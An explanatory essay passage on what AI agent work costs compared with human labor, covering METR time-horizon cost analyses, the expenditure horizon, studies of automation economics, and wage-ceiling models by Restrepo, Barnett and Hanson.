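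If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year. So even if a new ability took only a year to become affordable, the affordable tasks would be about a tenth as long as the longest ones AI could do. This applies only if new abilities start out more expensive than human labor, which is disputed for agents doing longer jobs.

### What METR's data show about agents

In December 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* examined whether the growth in time horizons came from spending more. Ord used a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart plots the time horizon each model reached against its budget for each task. METR's total bill for each model was unsuitable because METR runs models until they stop improving, and sometimes far beyond that point, so the bill can be many times what the result required.

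Dividing a model's budget per task by its time horizon gives an hourly cost. For example, a model that needs $30 a task to reach a two-hour horizon costs $15 an hour. Each model has a minimum hourly cost, beyond which each extra dollar extends the horizon by less than the last. This minimum ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

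Costs were much higher near the models' limits. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its performance began to level off. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour for tasks of about 45 minutes and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times as much as the engineer, at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, where it still failed half the time. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and expected practical uses to fall further behind METR's trend. Ord also warned that METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from the price of o1, an expensive model, so their true costs could be several times lower.

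A 2026 reply on an online forum used METR's records of individual runs to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. It divided the cost of the tokens by the cost of the human work for each model's successful runs on tasks close to its time horizon. The median ratio for the frontier models of the time was about 3%, and the ratio did not trend upward as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

The two results differ so much because Ord's budget is a ceiling on what a model may spend on any one task, and most tasks cost far less. METR calculates the horizon from tasks of many lengths, so a higher ceiling can lengthen the horizon by allowing a few expensive successes on very long tasks. Ord's method then divides the price of a success on, say, a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but reaching a horizon in that range took a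 budget of more than $10. Across models, according to the reply, the method gave costs 9 to 64 times higher than the median cost of a successful run. With the reply's newer prices, even Ord's method gave $5 to $59 an hour, less than the engineer cost in every case.

This is a strong objection to using Ord's figures as the typical cost of a task. But the 3% is also biased, because it counts only successes, and a model probably succeeds on the tasks that are cheap for it. Nobody knows what it would have cost to complete the other half of the tasks, or whether any amount would have been enough. Including the failed runs raised the median for early reasoning models such as o1 and o3, but barely changed it for most others. The median also doesn't reflect the occasional very expensive run, which a company still has to pay for.

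Another test in the reply avoids most of these problems. It capped spending on each task at a fraction of human cost and counted any success that cost more than the cap as a failure. Even with a cap of 1/32 of human cost, the time horizon doubled about every three months, almost as fast as with no cap. If higher spending relative to human cost had driven the trend, the cap should have slowed it much more.

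The dispute also depends on whether cost is measured in dollars or relative to the cost of human work. Suppose people charge $120 an hour, and one model does a one-hour task for $3 while its successor does a ten-hour task for $30. The AI's cost has grown tenfold, but so has the cost of the human work, so the ratio between them is still 0.025. AI would keep its price advantage however long this pattern continued. If the successor instead needs $300 for the ten-hour task, the ratio rises to 0.25, and two more such steps would make AI much more expensive than people. The capped results suggest that most of the progress on METR's tasks came without a rise in this ratio.

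However, METR's tasks have clear goals and answers that a computer can check. Engineers spend much of their day working out what the task is, using their knowledge of the company and its customers. An agent without that knowledge may try many more wrong approaches as a job gets longer, so its costs could grow faster than a human's.

### Paying for failures

If a company can keep retrying a task until an attempt succeeds, the expected cost, including failures and checking, is:

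(cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

Suppose an attempt costs 3% as much as human labor, as in the reply, checking it takes a person 10% of the time the task would have taken, and half the attempts succeed. Each success then costs (0.03 + 0.10) ÷ 0.5 = 0.26, or about a quarter of the human cost, and most of that is checking. Doubling the price of tokens raises the total only to 0.32, but it rises to 0.86 if checking takes 40% of the time. By Ord's figure for o3 at its limit, an attempt alone costs 2.9 times as much as a person, and with checking at 10%, each success costs about six times as much.

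The formula is correct only if a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. A 50% success rate may instead mean that the model can do half the tasks and will always fail at the others. The company should then have the model try each task once and give the failures to a person, which costs 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.63 of doing everything by hand. This is half the saving that the formula gives. The formula also leaves out mistakes that checking misses, and a mistake that reaches customers can cost more than the task was worth.

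### When more money stops helping

Pass-or-fail tasks can't show how much more improvement a larger budget would bring. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure that can, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their improvements took 142 hours of work and together made training 9.8% faster. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates of the work behind other improvements, and estimated that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an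 hour.

METR then gave six AI models the March 2026 record and let each try to beat it, spending up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50 to 60% of those two gains, since some of the changes were tricks that worked only for this exact target.

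Experiments on the chips made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, so free tokens would have reduced the cost of those runs by only 10 to 30%. METR gave each agent constant access to 32 chips and thinks the agents used them wastefully. Its figure for human work excludes computing, which makes human work look cheaper, although the two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. METR expects that cheaper experiments would not change the horizons dramatically, because the agents' progress had nearly stopped.

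The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a 1% gain really costs $1,000 of human labor, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs $10,000 the horizon rises to $14,400. These figures also make it possible to trace how an agent's returns decline. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $160 at the low estimate, $2,300 at the middle one and $9,400 at the high one. Dividing each horizon by the matching human cost gives the improvement it had made by then:

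| Spent on GPT-5.5 | Speedup so far | Speedup from the same money spent on people, at $2,500 per 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $160 | 0.16% | 0.06% |
| $2,300 | 0.92% | 0.92% |
| $9,400 | 0.94% | 3.8% |

The first $160 bought more than twice as much from the agent as it would have from a person, and the last $7,100 bought almost nothing. METR compares the work to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks them quickly and cheaply, but sending it back doesn't double the harvest. A person is slower but can reach higher. So agents can do the work they are capable of for a few percent of human cost, as the forum reply found, and still be a poor use of a large budget on a hard problem. Ord's high figures come from the part of the curve where returns are already falling.

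A better model can make progress where a weaker one gets stuck, and METR's results are already out of date. *METR introduces a new metric*, in The Decoder, notes that the study left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says that Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends and needs 26% fewer steps for similar results. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, Opus 5 scored 30% in July, against 1.5% for Opus 4.8, and ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. If an agent's returns no longer fall faster than a person's, the two curves never cross and there is no expenditure horizon to measure.

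Until then, a company can avoid most of the expensive part of the curve by switching from the agent to a person once another dollar would buy more from the person. METR did not measure people and agents working together, which is how most researchers use AI. Working together could be cheaper than either alone, though AI assistance made people's work worse in an earlier METR study.

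## What would set the price of AI work, and what would happen to wages?

An employer saves money by automating a task if setting up the AI, running it and checking its work cost less than the wages saved. The employer pays for setup once but for running and checking every time, so setup is easier to justify when the task is repeated often.

Checking an agent's work often costs more than running the agent, as in the earlier example of an agent that fails half the time. Lari Hämäläinen, a senior partner at McKinsey, gives a rule of thumb in *McKinsey: Cheaper AI models, bigger AI bills* (Estrada, 2026). If a task takes a person an hour and someone can check an agent's work in six minutes, the agent can be worth using once it succeeds more than 10% of the time. The rule leaves out running costs, and if each attempt costs 3% as much as the person, the threshold rises to 13%. Running costs are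 also hard to predict, since the same task can cost up to 30 times more on one run than on another.

### When setup decides

Setup costs dominate in the best-known study of employers' choice between AI and workers, *Beyond AI Exposure*, by Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024). They asked which visual tasks, such as inspecting products or reading medical scans, American businesses could do more cheaply with computer vision. They picked 420 visual tasks from a government database of occupations and surveyed people who knew the work about how accurate a worker has to be. Then they estimated the cost of adapting an existing vision model to that standard and running it for five years, and compared it with five years of pay for the time workers spend on the task.

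One of their examples is a bakery with five bakers who earn $48,000 a year each. Checking ingredients is about 6% of a baker's duties, so automating it would save roughly $14,000 a year. The system would cost $1.765 million to build and $243,000 a year to maintain. Even counting benefits as well as wages, a firm would need about 150 bakers to recover those engineering costs alone. Running the system for the five bakers would cost at most $240 a year.

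Svanberg and colleagues found that firms would save money by automating 23% of vision tasks, measured by pay. Those tasks account for 0.4% of all pay. The share of vision tasks worth automating would rise to 88% if a single system could do each task for the whole economy. For firms building their own systems, it would reach only 49% even if data and computing were free and a small team could do the engineering.

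Journalists often misreport the 23%. In *Nvidia VP Says AI Costs ‘Far’ More Than Human Employees*, Shibu (2026) calls it a share of jobs. In *‘The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees’*, Rogelberg (2026) calls it a share of the roles in which vision is a primary part of the work. 36% of jobs included at least one vision task, and 8% included one worth automating. The 8% is about 23% of the 36%, which may explain the confusion, but vision tasks made up no more than 30% of the work in any occupation.

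The study is now mainly of historical interest because it used 2022 wages and assumed that a firm would have to train a model for each task. Frontier models in 2026 can often judge a photograph without special training, which removes much of the setup cost, but someone still has to install the camera and change how the bakers work.

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, extended the method by letting firms automate part of a task. Partial automation is often cheapest because each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. In one of their examples, a small vision model replaces 80% of the human work of sorting images into two categories, but only 35% when there are 500 categories. A model 20 times as large, trained on four times the data for five times as many steps, replaces 91% of the work with two categories and 75% with 500. Using new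 cost estimates, they found that firms acting alone would automate work that accounts for 10.8% of the pay for vision tasks, mostly through partial automation. If all the firms in an industry group shared one system, the figure would be 96.7%, and if the whole economy did, 99.6%.

Language models are closer to the shared case, because a developer trains one model and sells it to many customers. Li and colleagues expect their reasoning to apply to language models but did not estimate how much work firms would automate with them. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, measured what language models can do across over 3,000 tasks, but not what it costs. Models completed tasks that take people three to four hours about 50% of the time in mid-2024 and 65% by late 2025, according to results quoted in om.co's *With AI, Headline isn’t the story* (2026). Mertens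 told MIT Sloan that firms are more likely to divide jobs between people and AI than to eliminate whole occupations.

*Artificial Effort* (2026) tested language models on tasks like those that researchers pay people to do online. The best models got 82.5% right at an average cost of under 25 cents a task, a fraction of what a person would earn. A cheaper model got 78% right for 3 cents a task, so the best models cost up to eight times as much for 4.5 percentage points more accuracy.

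Low running costs have not led firms to use AI wherever it could help. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) used a language model to estimate how much time AI could save on each task, then compared the estimates with 2025 data on the use of Anthropic's Claude. Claude was used little or not at all for 79% of the 7,159 tasks on which AI could save at least a quarter of the time. Some of these tasks need live interaction, private data or access to a company's own software, and for those the main obstacle is setup, which cheaper tokens would not remove.

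### Company AI bills

Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice president of applied deep learning, told Axios in April 2026 that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees" (*AI can cost more than human workers now*, 2026). Rogelberg and Shibu both presented this as evidence that AI costs more than human workers.

Catanzaro was describing a research team that builds AI models, and as Om Malik pointed out on om.co, such a team naturally spends more on computing than on salaries. Much of the computing is for training and testing models, which nobody could do by hand. Suppose a team spends $10 million a year on salaries and $50 million on computing. Its computing bill is 5 times its salary bill, but that figure isn't a cost ratio, because a cost ratio compares two ways of doing the same work. If $1 million of the computing runs coding agents that do work the team would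 otherwise have to hire $20 million worth of engineers to do, the cost ratio for that work is 0.05.

Axios also reported that Uber's chief technology officer had already used up the company's AI budget for 2026. So Uber's staff used more AI than the company had planned for, perhaps because it was cheap for what it did. The extra use might also have been wasteful. Fortune (2026) reported that one company with a large AI bill had encouraged use by ranking its teams on how much they used AI tools. To tell good value from waste, a company would have to compare what each task cost with AI to what it would have cost with a person.

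### Will AI work sell for what it costs to produce?

The price of AI work can be lower or higher than the cost of producing it. Keith Lee, a finance professor, told Rogelberg that flat subscriptions may not cover the cost of serving heavy users. According to Hämäläinen, AI vendors are keeping some of the savings from more efficient models as profit.

In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. His evidence, quoted by Willison (2025), was a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That is several times faster than tenfold a year, and it measures the price of tokens rather than finished tasks. Better evidence is the price of achieving a given test score, which has been measured to fall 5- to 10-fold a year. Altman's rate is at the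 top of that range.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman also predicted that the cost of intelligence would eventually fall to near the cost of electricity. That is far below today's prices. A chip and its cooling use roughly 1 kilowatt, which costs 8 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 3% of a $2.50 hourly rent. If chips and buildings were free, leaving only the cost of electricity, AI would be about 30 times cheaper. An AI worker that needs 25 chips, the central brain-based estimate, would then cost $2 an hour instead of $62.50.

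Altman's prediction depends on machines taking over the building of data centers. Without that, the fall in cost could take decades. If hardware prices fell tenfold every 10 to 16 years, as they did in the period AI Impacts studied, a 30-fold fall would take 15 to 24 years. The total cost would take even longer to approach the cost of electricity, because newer chips also use less electricity for the same work.

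In 80,000 Hours' 2024 podcast *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman, a researcher who has written about the economics of advanced AI, considers AI that matches top professionals while using 20 watts, as the brain does. A cent of electricity would then produce advice or research that costs hundreds of dollars today. Each chip could make so much money that companies would rush to build more.

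The same gap between value and cost can keep prices high while chips are scarce. Suppose an AI worker runs on one chip that costs $2.50 an hour to supply, and there are a million chips. If employers have a million jobs for which they would pay at least $60 an hour, they will bid the price up to about $60. A chip's owner then earns in 15 days what the chip would normally earn in a year, and will want to buy more chips. As more chips are made, AI workers take on less valuable jobs and the price falls toward $2.50, but building chip factories and power plants takes years.

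AI developers might not keep the profit. If several of them offer equally good models, they have to bid against each other for chips, and most of the $60 goes to whoever owns or makes the chips. Running the AI would then cost the developer nearly $60 an hour. So chip rental prices based on today's demand may be a poor guide to what the first human-level systems will cost to run, even if we know exactly how much computation they need.

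### Restrepo's ceiling on pay

If an AI can do a job for $60 an hour, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than $60 for the same work. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, builds a model of the whole economy on this idea. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of valuable work, given enough computation, and that the world's stock of computing power keeps growing. The pay for a skill can then be no higher than:

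value of a unit of computing × units needed to replace the skill

If a chip-hour is worth $2.50 and replacing an hour of an accountant's work takes 25 chips, the accountant can earn at most $62.50 an hour. An accountant who can also do work that takes 40 chips to replace could earn up to $100 an hour by switching to it.

A better algorithm can lower the ceiling. If AI learns to do the accountant's work with 5 chips instead of 25, the ceiling falls to $12.50. But if AI becomes five times as efficient at everything, each chip produces five times as much, so a chip-hour is worth $12.50 and the ceiling stays at $62.50. Accountants are therefore hurt when AI improves faster at accounting than at other work.

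In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does at least part of all "bottleneck" work, the work that has to expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy. People may keep other work, such as hospitality or live performance, entirely to themselves if the chips are more useful elsewhere. But their pay can't rise above the ceiling, because employers would then use chips instead.

Total wages do not fall in this model, although some people's wages do. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they did before. If they stay in the wider economy, they must be at least as productive there, so they earn at least as much in total. Wages still shrink toward zero as a share of the economy, because computing power keeps growing and the number of people doesn't grow with it.

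That would take far more chips than the world has. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers can perform 10^21 FLOP/s, and puts the brain's computing power at 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP/s. At the low end, 4 billion workers are equivalent to 4 × 10^25 FLOP/s, 40,000 times the capacity of those computers. In Restrepo's formula, people would therefore earn nearly all the income until computing power had grown many thousandfold.

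How suddenly wages change during the transition depends on whether human-level AI is expensive when it arrives. If the methods exist but chips are scarce, firms automate each task only when they have enough computing power to make it worthwhile, and wages change gradually. If chips are already plentiful, firms automate a task as soon as AI can do it, and workers' pay drops suddenly to the ceiling when their last remaining task is automated.

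### Could wages fall below subsistence?

The argument about a zone without AI works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needs land, it has to compete for it with the rest of the economy. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects the harm to be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for Epoch AI, is less optimistic about this. Matthew Barnett uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

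output = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Here A is the level of technology, L is labor (including AI workers), K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. A worker's wage is the extra output from one more unit of labor. If the exponents are 0.6 for labor, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, and technology stays the same, then:

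| What grows 1,000-fold | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Labor only | Fall by 94% |
| Labor and capital | Fall by 50% |
| Labor, capital and land | Stay the same |

Barnett thinks AI workers could at first multiply faster than factories and railroads, which would push wages down, as in the first row. But AI would also speed up research, and better technology raises wages. In the second row, doubling A would cancel the whole fall, so Barnett finds it plausible that wages would hold steady or rise for many years. In the long run, technology approaches physical limits while land and energy stay scarce, so each additional AI worker lowers wages. Because an AI could use less energy than a person needs to live, wages could fall too low for people to afford food.

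Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. These are guesses and don't come from the formula. With the exponents above, even a millionfold increase in labor and capital would cut wages only to a quarter of their starting level. A fall below subsistence within 20 years would need another cause, such as a severe shortage of capital, or land mattering much more than it does in this example. Barnett also expects that people could live well on investments, government payments or charity even if their wages collapsed.

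A common reply is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Suppose an AI that costs $1 an hour can write 100 reports or translate 10 documents in an hour, while a person can write one report or translate one document. In the time it takes to translate a document, the AI could write ten reports, but the person could write only one. More work gets done if the person translates and the AI writes, so the person still has a job.

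But the AI can translate a document for 10 cents, so nobody will pay the person more than 10 cents an hour. Barnett answers that comparative advantage guarantees a gain from trade but not a wage that anyone can live on. The wage would be higher if AI were scarce. If there were enough valuable work for the chips to raise the price of an hour of the AI's time to $100, the person could earn up to $10 an hour.

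### Hanson and the cost of a copy

Wages can also fall a long way just because workers are easy to copy. The economist Robin Hanson explores this in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, about a future where computers run emulations of particular human brains, or "ems." An em thinks and works like the person whose brain it copies. If an em costs $5 an hour to run and can earn $50, people will keep making copies to earn the difference, until there are so many that the wage is close to $5. If hardware gets cheaper, the wage falls too. In this future, ordinary people can't compete at such wages and live mainly on what they own.

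Hanson and Restrepo both tie wages to the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker, but they disagree about what the hardware will be worth. Hanson assumes that manufacturers keep adding computers until renting one costs little more than making and powering it. Altman's prediction requires this too. In Restrepo's model, once AI can do all bottleneck work, each additional chip adds the same amount to output. A chip's value, and so the ceiling on wages, then stops falling even if chips become very cheap to make. Barnett rejects Restrepo's assumption because chips also need land and energy, and when those run short, each new chip adds less than the last.
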